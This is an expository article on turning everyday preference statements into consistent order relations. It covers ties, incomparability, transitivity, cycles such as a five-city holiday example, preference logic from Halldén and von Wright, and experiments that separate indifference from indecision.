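# Turning everyday preference statements into consistent order relations

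## Preference statements, order relations and how they clash

A preference statement compares options from one person's point of view, as in "I prefer tea to coffee", "either train suits me" or "the new flat is at least as good as the old one". Logicians and decision theorists translate these statements into precisely defined relations between pairs of options, then check whether any ordering of the options satisfies every statement. Sometimes none does, even though the person meant every statement and none sounds odd by itself.

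The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person or group compares one item with another. Border's *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (2012) points out that "I prefer to ride my motorcycle" does not yet express a preference in the technical sense, because it leaves out the alternative. The alternatives should also exclude one another, as destinations for a single holiday do. Someone who prefers a dog to a cat might happily own both, so that statement must be made more precise before it compares definite alternatives.

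### Four relations between two options

Weak preference, "at least as good as", is the usual starting point, because it is enough to define the other three relations.

| Relation | Symbol | A sentence that states it | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | x ≽ y | "Tea is at least as good as coffee." | the basic relation |
| Strict preference | x ≻ y | "Tea is better than coffee." | x ≽ y, and not y ≽ x |
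| Indifference | x ∼ y | "Tea and coffee are equally good." | x ≽ y and y ≽ x |
| Incomparability | x ∥ y | "Tea is not better than coffee, nor worse, nor equally good." | neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x |

A weak preference, such as "tea is at least as good as coffee", leaves open whether tea is better or the two are equally good. The terms "weak" and "strict" don't refer to intensity, so a strict preference can be very slight. It follows from the definitions that strict preference is asymmetric (if tea is better than coffee, coffee is not better than tea), while indifference is symmetric (it holds in both directions).

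Incomparability is the hardest of the four to recognise in speech because it closely resembles indifference. Border imagines someone choosing between a vacation in Cork, Ireland, and one in Ayr, Scotland, with no feeling to go on. The two places are incomparable for that person, who is not indifferent because indifference is itself a feeling about how the two compare.

### Transitivity and completeness

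A weak preference relation is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. Two further rules follow, both of which Border lists:

- x ≽ y and y ≻ z give x ≻ z
- x ≻ y and y ≽ z give x ≻ z

To prove the upper rule, we first get x ≽ z by transitivity. If z ≽ x also held, then together with x ≽ y it would give z ≽ y, which y ≻ z excludes. So x is strictly better than z. A similar argument proves the lower rule. Therefore, if any comparison in a chain of "at least as good as" comparisons is strict, the comparison between the two ends is also strict.

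These rules also give us a way to tell a tie from incomparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which calls incomparable pairs "incommensurable", uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two careers were tied, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be, so the original two were not tied. Some philosophers reject this conclusion. Some of them think that one career is better or the two are equally good, but the chooser does not know which. Others think the difficulty arises because "at least as good as" is vague.

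A relation is complete if, for every two options, at least one is at least as good as the other, so that no pair is incomparable. Economists commonly assume completeness, but many everyday choices don't require it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who has to pick one of five objects and knows that she prefers A to the others doesn't need to rank B, C, D and E among themselves. Once the person thinks or learns more, some gaps in a ranking can be filled in only one way, while others could be filled in several. Some gaps may never be filled. For example, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

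A *partial preorder* is a weak preference relation that is transitive, counts every option as at least as good as itself, and may leave some options incomparable. A *total preorder* is transitive and complete, so it compares every pair of options and ranks them all, with ties allowed. For a finite list of options, this amounts to giving each option a score, with equal scores for ties. There are 75 such rankings of four options and 541 of five.

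### Three small clashes

The simplest clash is between two statements, "A is at least as good as B" (A ≽ B) and "B is better than A" (B ≻ A). They contradict each other even without transitivity, because B ≻ A means by definition that A ≽ B does not hold. If the second statement were instead "B is at least as good as A", the two would be consistent and would together mean that A and B are tied.

Two ties in a row can clash with a strict preference between the ends, as in "A and B are equally good", "B and C are equally good" and "A is better than C". The ties include C ≽ B and B ≽ A, so C ≽ A by transitivity, which contradicts A ≻ C. Even careful people can make statements that clash this way. A well-known example has 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the rest with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so a person may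 call every neighbouring pair equally good and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) gave up transitive indifference and built a theory around the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in value that a person can detect. Border thinks any sensible notion of strict preference must be transitive, but grants that ties may not be, because our senses are limited. So when "equally good" only means "I can't tell them apart", a clash of this kind is weak evidence that the person is confused.

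The remaining clash is a circle, in which A is better than B, B than C, and C than A. Transitivity turns the first two comparisons into A ≻ C, which contradicts C ≻ A. The encyclopedia retells Schumm's example of how a person might form such a circle. Three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. To this person, boxes 1 and 2 differ only in the red ball, which is nicer in box 1. Boxes 2 and 3 differ only in the green ball, which is nicer in box 2, and boxes 3 and 1 differ only in the blue ball, which is nicer in box 3. The result is a circle of strict preferences. Yet the red ball in box 1 is nicer than the one in box 2, while both tie with the one in box 3. The green and blue balls follow the same pattern, so the circle of boxes comes from three cases in which ties are not transitive.

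People disagree about whether a rational person may keep such a circle of preferences. The most famous argument against it is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start over. The argument assumes that she can compare packages of stamps and money, and that, whatever trades she has already made, she would always pay some sum, however small, for the next swap. A collector who sees where the trades are leading can stop paying without changing her preferences.

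### Five holiday cities

Real statements mix the relations, which can make a clash among them harder to spot. Suppose a person planning one holiday describes five cities as follows.

| | Statement | Links |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | "I prefer Athens to Bergen" | A ≻ B |
| (2) | "Bergen is at least as good as Cork" | B ≽ C |
| (3) | "Cork and Dubrovnik are about the same to me" | C ≽ D, D ≽ C |
| (4) | "I'd take Dubrovnik over Athens" | D ≻ A |
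| (5) | "Edinburgh beats all of them" | E ≻ A, E ≻ B, E ≻ C, E ≻ D |

A link is one elementary comparison, strict or weak. A tie gives two weak links, one in each direction, and "all of them" in statement (5) gives four strict links, so the five sentences yield nine links. The table lists "about the same" as a tie and "I'd take" as a strict preference, which are natural readings but not the only possible ones.

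No two of these statements contradict each other, and someone who checked them in pairs would find nothing wrong. The contradiction appears only when the first four come together:

1. Bergen is at least as good as Cork, and Cork at least as good as Dubrovnik, so B ≽ D.
2. Athens is better than Bergen, and Bergen is at least as good as Dubrovnik, so A ≻ D.
3. By statement (4), D ≻ A.

The links form the cycle A ≻ B ≽ C ∼ D ≻ A. Athens would need a higher score than itself, so none of the 75 possible rankings of the four cities satisfies every link. Allowing some cities to be incomparable doesn't remove the contradiction, because deriving it uses transitivity but not completeness.

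The argument uses only half of the tie between Cork and Dubrovnik, namely C ≽ D. The contradiction would remain if the person had said only that Cork is at least as good as Dubrovnik. It would also remain if statement (4) were a weak preference, because one strict preference is enough to make a cycle contradictory. If every preference in the cycle were weak, there would be no contradiction, and the four cities would be tied.

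Edinburgh cannot be part of a circle, because all its links lead away from it and a circle has to return to where it began. Edinburgh can therefore be ranked first, whatever the person decides about the other four cities.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

The study of how preferences fit together goes back at least to Aristotle's *Topics*, but the first complete systems of preference logic are in Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), Halldén added two connectives to propositional logic, "better" and "equally as good as". He made both transitive, and "better" asymmetric.

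He also distinguished two senses of "equally as good as". In the positive sense, two things are equal in value if whatever is better than one is better than the other, and likewise for whatever is worse. In the negative sense, they are equal if neither is better. The negative sense doesn't distinguish a tie from incomparability, so anyone who records "neither is better" as a tie has already assumed that the case of Raz's lawyer is a tie.

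Halldén gave a mechanical test for whether preferences can hold together in the theory with the negative sense. We write the preferences down and keep adding what the principles imply, reversing each tie, joining "p is better than q" and "q is better than r" into "p is better than r", and so on, until a contradiction turns up. If none does, we split the formula into cases, one for each way two items might relate, and carry on. The three steps that exposed the holiday circle are the same kind of argument.

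Von Wright kept "better" one-way and transitive and added principles for preferences between general states of affairs, with other things equal. In *The logic of preference reconsidered*, von Wright (1972) still found little consensus among logicians about the basic laws of preferring. He thought the apparent reason was that there are several concepts of preference, which a logical theory has to keep apart.

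### Choosing from whatever is on offer

A system that chooses for someone seldom knows in advance which options will be available, since flights sell out and hotels close. This is the practical reason for deriving an order from the person's statements. On the traditional account of rational choice, which Bossert and Suzumura (2007) set out, one preference relation must determine the chosen options from any set the decision maker may face. These are either the greatest options (at least as good as everything else in the set) or the maximal ones (nothing in the set is better). If A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, the set of all three has neither kind, because for each option the set contains a better one. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) shows that when every finite set of options may come up, choice can follow from a preference relation if and only if the relation contains no cycle of strict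 preferences.

That condition is weaker than transitivity, and the holiday statements meet it as given. A system could use only the direct comparisons, and it would then pick Edinburgh if all five cities were available. If Edinburgh sold out, the system could offer Cork or Dubrovnik, since the person has named no other city as better than either. Yet statements (1) to (3) together put Athens above Dubrovnik.

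The system's picks would also change oddly with the list. If the person, asked again, calls Bergen and Cork equally good, the system may offer either when choosing between those two. Once Athens is on the list, Bergen drops out because Athens is better, but Cork stays because no statement compares it with Athens. The system now treats the two cities differently, although the person called them equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a relation that is both transitive and complete rules this out. A partial preorder can therefore have the same problem, even though it contains no contradiction.

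Critics of consistency across lists point out that the options on a list can give the chooser information. A visitor who would stay at a friend's house for tea may reasonably go home when offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the friend. A list of flights rarely gives the chooser this kind of information.

To turn a person's statements into an order, someone has to decide which relation each statement expresses and which options it compares, then write down the links. They then have to choose what kind of order to require and test whether one is consistent with the links. If none is, they have to find the statements that clash. Then either the person decides what to change, or someone repairs the set without asking them.

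## Deciding whether a sentence states a strict preference, a tie or neither

Most everyday wordings have one natural reading as a strict preference, a weak preference or a tie. A few could express more than one relation, and which one we choose can determine whether a set of statements is consistent.

| Wording | Usual reading | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I prefer x to y", "I'd rather have x than y", "I'd take x over y" | x ≻ y | "I'd rather" may apply only to today |
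| "x is at least as good as y" | x ≽ y | It is easy to hear as praise and record as x ≻ y |
| "x is no worse than y" | x ≽ y | Taken literally, it only denies that y is better |
| "x is as good as y" | x ≽ y or x ∼ y | It is literally weak, but speakers often mean a tie |
| "x is not as good as y" | y ≻ x | Taken literally, it only denies x ≽ y |
| "x and y are about the same" | x ∼ y | There may be a small difference |
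| "Either is fine", "I don't mind" | x ∼ y | It may mean only that both are acceptable |
| "I have no preference" | x ∼ y or no link | It has at least four meanings |
| "I can't decide" | no link | It can later turn into any of the relations |
| "x is not better than y" | x ≻ y is false | It gives y ≽ x only if the order is complete |

"As good as" literally expresses a weak preference. Someone can say "Dubrovnik is as good as Cork, in fact better" without contradicting herself, whereas "Dubrovnik and Cork are equally good, in fact Dubrovnik is better" is contradictory. Listeners still tend to hear "as good as" as a tie, because a speaker who thought Dubrovnik better would usually say so.

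If statement (3) about the five holiday cities had been "Dubrovnik is as good as Cork", the way it was read would determine whether the five statements were consistent. The weak reading gives only D ≽ C, and all five statements fit the ranking Edinburgh, Dubrovnik, Athens, Bergen, Cork. Reading it as a tie also gives C ≽ D, which closes the cycle and makes the statements contradictory. If nobody can ask the person which they meant, the weak reading is the more cautious one to record, because a missing link can hide a contradiction but can't create one.

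"Either is fine" may not mean a tie. A guest who would happily eat soup or salad may still like soup more, and people also say "I don't mind" to let someone else choose. Asking "Which would you pick if it were only up to you?" often reveals a preference.

### Why "not better" is weaker than it looks

"Tea is not better than coffee" leaves three possibilities: coffee is better, the two are tied, or they are incomparable. Coffee is at least as good as tea in the first two cases but not in the third. The sentence therefore implies "coffee ≽ tea" only when the preference relation is complete, which rules out incomparability.

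Suppose someone says that tea is not better than coffee, that coffee is not better than juice, and that tea is better than juice. If the order must be complete, the first two statements mean that coffee is at least as good as tea and juice is at least as good as coffee. By transitivity, juice is at least as good as tea, which contradicts the third statement. If the order can leave some pairs unranked, there is no contradiction, because coffee can be incomparable with both tea and juice. A translator who converts "x is not better than y" into "y is at least as good as x" has assumed completeness, perhaps without noticing, and may report a contradiction where there is none.

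### Four meanings of "no preference"

| What the person means | What they might add | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| An exact tie | "They're worth exactly the same to me" | x ≽ y and y ≽ x |
| A difference too small to notice | "I can't tell them apart" | No noticeable difference, without treating it as a tie that can be chained |
| Indecision | "I haven't made up my mind" | No link yet |
| Incomparability | "I've thought it through, and neither is at least as good as the other" | Both x ≽ y and y ≽ x are false |

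Indecision and incomparability are easy to confuse because neither adds a link. But indecision leaves the question open, so only incomparability, which is a definite claim, can conflict with other statements.

Whether the holiday statements are consistent depends on what the person meant by "about the same to me" in statement (3). In the other statements, the person ranks Dubrovnik above Athens, Athens above Bergen, and Bergen at least as high as Cork, which implies that Dubrovnik is better than Cork. If "about the same to me" expressed indecision, the other statements settle the matter and there is no conflict. If it meant that the two cities are tied or incomparable, the statements conflict. They also conflict if it meant an unnoticeable difference, because the person puts Dubrovnik clearly above Athens and Athens clearly above Bergen. So it is worth asking what the person meant by statement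 (3) before asking them to give up any of the others.

### Halldén's two senses of "equally good"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Halldén's two senses of equality, which help to tell some of these meanings apart. Two things p and q are equal in the positive sense if they compare alike with everything, and in the negative sense if neither is better. The positive sense is stricter and implies the negative one. If p were better than q, the two would compare differently with q, because p would be better than q but q is not better than itself.

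Two options can be equal in the negative sense, meaning that neither is better, without being equal in the positive sense, which requires that anything better than one is also better than the other. Suppose a person thinks neither Cork nor Dubrovnik is better, even when the Cork trip includes a free breakfast, but she prefers Cork with breakfast to plain Cork. Cork and Dubrovnik are then equal in the negative sense but not in the positive sense, because Cork with breakfast is better than plain Cork but not better than Dubrovnik.

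Halldén's Theory B uses the negative sense of "equal", in which two things are equal whenever neither is better, and also makes equality transitive. It therefore cannot represent this person's preferences consistently. Cork with breakfast equals Dubrovnik and Dubrovnik equals plain Cork, so Cork with breakfast must equal plain Cork, but she has said that it is better. Theory B also postulates connectedness, which means that for any two things, either one is better or they are equal. This is automatically true under the negative definition. Halldén's Theory A uses the positive sense and treats connectedness as optional.

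In a total preorder the two senses coincide. If neither option is better, completeness makes them tied, and tied options compare in the same way with everything else.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, applied a similar idea to observed choices. Economists had commonly held that the preferences a person reveals by choosing must be complete. Eliaz and Ok relaxed the usual consistency condition on choices and showed that an observer may then be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, explain that this method counts two options as indifferent only if the person treats them alike in comparison with every other option. In their example, someone's choice varies when she is offered x and y, and when she is offered x and z, but she always picks y over z. She can't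 be indifferent in both of the cases where her choice varies, because then y and z would also be tied. It is more reasonable to think that she can't compare x with the others.

This method considers only whether a person ever chooses an option, not how often. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that someone who picks x over y 99 times in 100 probably prefers x and occasionally slips, yet the method would class the pair as a tie or as indecision. The method also needs a third option to distinguish a tie from indecision. If Cork and Dubrovnik are the only cities on the list, they trivially compare in the same way with all the others, even for someone who finds them incomparable.

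### The small-improvement test

The breakfast example works as a test because it adds the missing third option. When a person says that neither Cork nor Dubrovnik is better, the questioner improves one of them slightly, checks that the person prefers the improved version to the original, and then asks the person to compare the improved version with the other city. There are three possible answers.

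- "Cork with breakfast is better." An exact tie predicts this answer, by the same reasoning as in Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist. It doesn't prove a tie, since a large enough improvement would also settle many cases of indecision or incomparability.
- "Still neither." Cork and Dubrovnik were not exactly tied. The person may have been unable to notice a difference, undecided, or faced with incomparable options.
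- "Dubrovnik is better." Dubrovnik is then better than plain Cork too. Either the person's earlier answer was wrong or their view has changed.

An unnoticeable difference can produce "still neither". Suppose a person notices only differences of more than 10 points on some scale of value, and Cork is worth 50 points and Dubrovnik 55. Raising Cork to 61 is a noticeable improvement, but Cork is then only 6 points ahead of Dubrovnik, so the person still sees no difference between them. Another noticeable improvement, to 72, puts Cork 17 points ahead, and the person should now prefer it.

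Two noticeable improvements in a row are always enough to make Cork noticeably better than Dubrovnik if the threshold for noticing a difference stays the same. This follows from semi-transitivity, a principle listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then any other option s is worse than p or better than r. The principle holds in semiorders, which model unnoticeable differences. Here p is Cork after two improvements, q is Cork after one, r is plain Cork and s is Dubrovnik. Dubrovnik was not noticeably better than plain Cork, so it must be noticeably worse than the twice-improved Cork. If the person still says "neither", the remaining explanations are indecision and incomparability.

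The test can't separate those two, because both lead to the same answers. It is more useful to ask whether the person expects more time or information to help. If they do, they are probably undecided, although they may be wrong about whether they could ever decide.

The test also fails if the person doesn't see the change as an improvement. A free breakfast is worth nothing to someone who never eats it, and a suspiciously low price may make a hotel less attractive, so the questioner has to check that the person prefers the improved option to the original. Very small improvements can mislead even when the person does prefer them. Someone may agree that a trip is better if it costs one euro less, but ignore the euro when comparing trips to two different cities. Answering "still neither" would then reflect a rough way of comparing rather than real difficulty in comparing the two trips. Larger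 improvements reduce this risk, but they also make it easier to mistake indecision for a tie, so trying several sizes is more informative than trying one.

### Experiments on ties and indecision

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, ran what amounts to a small-improvement test with 21 steps. Participants chose between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, and won 15 euros if a ball of their chosen colour came out. They knew the mix in Urn A, which changed by five balls from one decision to the next, but not the mix in Urn B, which stayed the same. In each decision they could instead select "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would then pick the urn.

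Someone for whom the two urns are exactly tied when Urn A offers a 45% chance should prefer Urn A at 50%. So a person who ranks all the options should choose the "indifferent" answer at most once. Of the 35 people in the main analysis, 48% chose it at least twice, and more than a third chose it three times or more. (Cettolin and Riedl had left out 20 others who made plainly inferior choices at the ends of the list, but the results were similar with them included.)

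Cettolin and Riedl ran another experiment to check whether participants just didn't care about a five-point difference in their chances. They replaced Urn B with a sure payment of 7.50 euros, and 90% of participants chose the "indifferent" answer at most once. The steps were the same size, so a general failure to notice or care about them can't explain the difference between the experiments' results.

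But people may also let chance decide because they like a mixture of the two urns, as insurance against choosing the wrong one. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed a further task to separate this taste for mixing from an inability to compare the urns. Among the participants who had shown the puzzling pattern, about half behaved as people with incomplete preferences would, and about a third as people with a taste for mixing would. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. Many of the people who selected "I am indifferent", their only alternative to picking an urn, therefore did not have a tie in mind.

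Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people report a tie separately from not knowing. The 639 participants compared pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank either gamble above the other, or choose "I rank Gambles 1 and 2 exactly the same" or "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn from their rankings to choose a gamble for them, and would ignore any question they answered with "I don't know".

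About 39% of the participants said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. They reported ties in about 4.5%. Participants seem to have understood the difference. When the two gambles were identical, 93% called them exactly the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs and to say "I don't know" about gambles that were further apart.

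Another 200 people saw some comparisons with information missing. In one, both gambles paid 14 dollars if the word was not a verb, and each paid a different unknown amount if it was. 51% called the gambles exactly the same, which is reasonable for someone with no idea which amount is larger, and 36% said they didn't know. Across all of these comparisons, 76% said "I don't know" at least once. The 3% from the main experiment is probably too low for everyday choices, because people often lack information about the options.

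Nielsen and Rigotti also had the 639 participants make the same comparisons with only the two strict answers available. Violations of transitivity became far more common, and the ties and "I don't know" answers from the other round could account for about a third of them. A questionnaire that offers only "x" and "y" may therefore create some of the contradictions it records. In the forced round, participants also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had given in the freer one. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that many of these reversals come from gaps in their preferences that people are unaware of, partly because reversals were most common on the questions where other participants said "I don't know". Mistakes could produce a similar pattern, since people probably also make more of them on hard questions.

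When choices involve no risk, ties seem more common than incomplete preferences. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 273 people chose from 50 menus of gift-card pairs, taking as many pairs from each menu as they liked. Some could also put off choosing, at a small cost. A complete ranking with ties allowed was the best match for 34% of participants, and one of two models with incomplete preferences was the best match for 22%. The rest fitted none of these models well. Of those who did fit, nearly 80% had at least one tie between different options. Nearly two thirds of the people with incomplete preferences had both ties and separate cases of indecision, so the same person may need both labels. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment with deferral, in which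 most people who sometimes put off choosing were also better explained by incomplete preferences than by a complete ranking.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that people may defer for other reasons, such as hoping to learn more. They also criticise Nielsen and Rigotti's payment scheme because it doesn't guarantee that honest answers pay best, and because a participant can't teach the algorithm to mix the gambles. In their own experiment, 218 people bet over 12 rounds on which of two shapes was larger, and could let chance pick the bet. Participants also stated, as a single figure or a range, what chance of winning a lottery would be worth as much as each bet.

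Participants left the bet at least partly to chance in 63% of rounds. In 32% of those rounds, their other answers indicated indifference, with both bets worth exactly a 50% chance. In 38%, they were consistent with mixing as insurance. The remaining 30% fitted neither explanation, and Halevy and colleagues attribute them to incomplete preferences. They regard this as a minimum, since people with incomplete preferences can also give answers that happen to fit a complete ranking.

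Halevy and colleagues also compared a pair of squares with a pair of rectangles of almost the same areas. People picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But they valued both bets at exactly 50% in half of the rounds with squares and only 18% of those with rectangles. They gave a range more often for rectangles (54% against 32%). Rectangles differ in both height and width, so a person has to weigh one difference against another. Cities differ in many more ways than rectangles, so when someone says that two cities are "about the same", it is worth offering "I can't compare them" as an alternative.

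### When silence turns into strict preference

Storing a correctly translated statement can still introduce a strict preference that the person never expressed. Statement (2), "Bergen is at least as good as Cork", gives one weak link, B ≽ C. Suppose a program keeps a single list of "at least as good as" pairs and applies the usual definition of strict preference, under which x ≻ y if the list contains x ≽ y but not y ≽ x. The list contains B ≽ C but not C ≽ B, so the program derives B ≻ C, meaning that Bergen is better than Cork. The person had left open whether the two were tied, but the program treated the missing pair as false. The definition is correct for a complete description of someone's preferences, but a list of statements is only a partial one.

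This error can create contradictions. Suppose the person softens statements (1) and (4) to "Athens is at least as good as Bergen" and "Dubrovnik is at least as good as Athens". Every statement in the circle is now weak, so the four cities can all be tied. But the program finds A ≽ B, B ≽ C and D ≽ A without their reverses, turns all three into strict preferences and still reports a contradiction.

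The same list can also hide a real contradiction. Some programs add every pair that follows by transitivity before they look for strict preferences. The original statements (1) to (4) form a circle, so this step adds every pair of the four cities in both directions. Since every pair now has its reverse, the program reports a four-way tie, even though the person said Athens was better than Bergen.

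Turning a tie into a strict preference also affects what a system offers. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) describes a user who wants protection from rain and is indifferent between a raincoat and an umbrella. An assistant that ranks the raincoat first will always suggest it when both are available, even though the user has given no reason to favor it.

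A missing reverse link is better evidence of a strict preference when someone has asked about every pair. Karnysheva and colleagues ask a large language model to compare each pair of options in both orders. The model can name either option or report a tie, and a separate symbol marks an invalid answer. Their program then derives strict preferences from missing reverse links. This is reasonable as long as the answers are valid, because a tie was one of the allowed answers for every pair. A person who volunteers five sentences about five cities has not been offered that option for most pairs.

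The remedy is to keep strict and weak links in separate lists from the start. For the holiday statements they are:

| List | Links |
|---|---|
| Strict | A ≻ B, D ≻ A, E ≻ A, E ≻ B, E ≻ C, E ≻ D |
| Weak | B ≽ C, C ≽ D, D ≽ C |

Strict links, weak links and denials go in three separate lists. A strict link x ≻ y requires x ≽ y and forbids y ≽ x, whatever the other statements imply. A weak link requires x ≽ y and forbids nothing. Among the denials, "x is not better than y" forbids x ≻ y, and incomparability forbids both x ≽ y and y ≽ x. Pairs about which the person is undecided stay off all three lists, ideally with a note to ask again.

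## Translating statements about kinds of things and about conditions

The statements about the five holiday cities compare single options, so each turns directly into links. Many everyday statements compare kinds of things instead. "I prefer fish to meat", for example, doesn't name a particular meal. If a restaurant serves either main dish with either red or white wine, there are four possible meals, and the speaker in some sense prefers the two fish meals to the two meat meals. A ranking contains only whole meals, so the translator has to decide which fish meals rank above which meat meals.

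Logicians call a fully described option, such as fish with red wine, an *outcome*. The four outcomes here are fish-red, fish-white, meat-red and meat-white.

### From kinds to outcomes

The two kinds compared in a preference statement can overlap. If the person planning a holiday says "I'd rather go somewhere warm than somewhere cheap", a city that is both warm and cheap falls on both sides of the comparison, and it can't be better than itself. Halldén and von Wright excluded the overlap by reading "p is better than q" as "p without q is better than q without p", or p ∧ ¬q over q ∧ ¬p, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The holiday statement then compares warm places that aren't cheap with cheap places that aren't warm.

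According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, von Wright also explained this reading in terms of changes. A person who prefers p to q would rather lose q than p if they have both, and would rather gain p than q if they have neither. In both cases, the choice is between having only p and having only q. Questions about losing or gaining something may also be easier to answer than questions about kinds in the abstract.

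Leaving out the overlap fails when one kind includes the other. Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, discuss an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which someone prefers working hard and earning a lot of money to working hard. Anyone who does the first also does the second, so removing the overlap leaves nothing on the first side. Hansson keeps a side whole if the subtraction would empty it, so the comparison becomes one between working hard and earning a lot of money, and working hard without earning a lot.

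Even when the kinds don't overlap, people rarely mean that everything of one kind is better than everything of the other. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, quote Hansson's remark to his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant only that it was better than a square table of similar height, wood, finish and price. A preference that holds other things equal is called *ceteris paribus*. Von Wright's logic includes this condition as the principle of amplification. For any feature r that the statement doesn't mention, "p is better than q" holds exactly when p is better than q both with r and without r. "I prefer fish to meat" therefore gives two links, fish-red ≻ meat-red and fish-white ≻ meat-white. It leaves open how fish-red compares with meat-white.

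Speakers don't always hold everything else fixed, so Bienvenu and colleagues have the translator list the fixed features. They write a strict statement as α ▷ β ‖ F, which means an outcome with α is better than an outcome with β whenever the two agree on everything in the list F. A non-strict statement, α ⊵ β ‖ F, means "at least as good as" instead of "better than". The translator adds a condition such as "with red wine" to both α and β.

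| Sentence | Translation | Links |
|---|---|---|
| "With the same wine, I prefer fish to meat" | fish ▷ meat ‖ {wine} | fish-red ≻ meat-red, fish-white ≻ meat-white |
| "With the same wine, fish is at least as good as meat" | fish ⊵ meat ‖ {wine} | fish-red ≽ meat-red, fish-white ≽ meat-white |
| "Any fish meal beats any meat meal" | fish ▷ meat ‖ ∅ (nothing fixed) | both fish meals ≻ both meat meals |
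| "With red wine, I prefer meat to fish" | meat ∧ red ▷ fish ∧ red ‖ ∅ | meat-red ≻ fish-red |

The list F affects which meals a tie makes equal. "Fish and meat are equally good" translates into two non-strict statements, one in each direction. With the wine held fixed, they make fish-red equal to meat-red and fish-white equal to meat-white. With nothing held fixed, they make all four meals equally good, so the person must also be indifferent to the wine.

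This translation turns general statements into ordinary links between outcomes. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that a set of such statements is contradictory exactly when its links form a cycle with at least one strict link, as the holiday statements did.

### Five readings of a general statement

A translator can compare only the best or worst outcomes of each kind instead of holding features fixed. Patel's doctoral thesis on recommending products, *Preference Handling in Decision-Making Problems* (2016), defines five readings of "I prefer α to β". The table applies them to fish and meat, where f stands for a fish meal, m for a meat meal, ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "at least one". The last column shows how many of the 75 possible rankings of the four meals satisfy each reading.

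| Reading | What has to be true | Formula | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every fish meal beats every meat meal | ∀f ∀m: f ≻ m | 9 |
| Ceteris paribus | Every fish meal beats the meat meal with the same wine | ∀f ∀m with the same wine: f ≻ m | 13 |
| Optimistic | The best fish meal beats the best meat meal | ∃f ∀m: f ≻ m | 29 |
| Pessimistic | The worst fish meal beats the worst meat meal | ∃m ∀f: f ≻ m | 29 |
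| Opportunistic | The best fish meal beats the worst meat meal | ∃f ∃m: f ≻ m | 57 |

Any ranking that satisfies the strong reading also satisfies the other four. The opportunistic reading excludes so few rankings that it is rarely a useful translation on its own.

The strong reading has the opposite problem, because it makes harmless pairs of statements contradictory. Suppose someone prefers fish to meat and white wine to red. On the strong reading, the first preference ranks fish with red wine above meat with white, and the second ranks them the other way round. The ceteris paribus reading never compares these two meals, so there is no contradiction. Patel makes the same point about a student who prefers London universities to Paris ones and highly ranked universities to others.

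Patel also found the problem in a written dialogue with a French directory service. A customer wanted a restaurant in the west of Paris with exotic food that was not too spicy. The operator suggested four restaurants, none of them in the west. The customer picked the Hungarian one, noticed where it was, and settled on a Russian restaurant in the 15th arrondissement. Patel translated the customer's wishes into three general preferences, about location, type of cuisine and spiciness. They contradict each other on the strong reading but are consistent on the ceteris paribus, optimistic and pessimistic readings, all of which put the Russian restaurant first.

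### When a condition reverses the preference

Suppose a diner says "I prefer fish to meat" and "with red wine I prefer meat to fish". The conditional statement compares only two meals, so it means meat-red ≻ fish-red on every reading. Whether the two statements are consistent depends on how we read the general one.

| Reading of "I prefer fish to meat" | Result | An order that satisfies both statements |
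|---|---|---|
| Strong | Contradictory, since it includes fish-red ≻ meat-red | none |
| Ceteris paribus | Contradictory for the same reason | none |
| Optimistic | Consistent | fish-white ≻ meat-red ∼ meat-white ≻ fish-red |
| Pessimistic | Consistent | meat-red ≻ fish-red ∼ fish-white ≻ meat-white |

Both of these orders also satisfy the opportunistic reading.

Patel builds the optimistic order with a procedure from earlier research that ranks meals from the top down. We first look for meals that are not on the losing side of any statement. Only fish-white qualifies, so it goes on the top level. A fish meal is now above every meat meal, which satisfies the general statement, so we cross that statement off. The two meat meals are then no longer on a losing side and take the second level. Placing meat-red there satisfies the conditional statement, and fish-red comes last.

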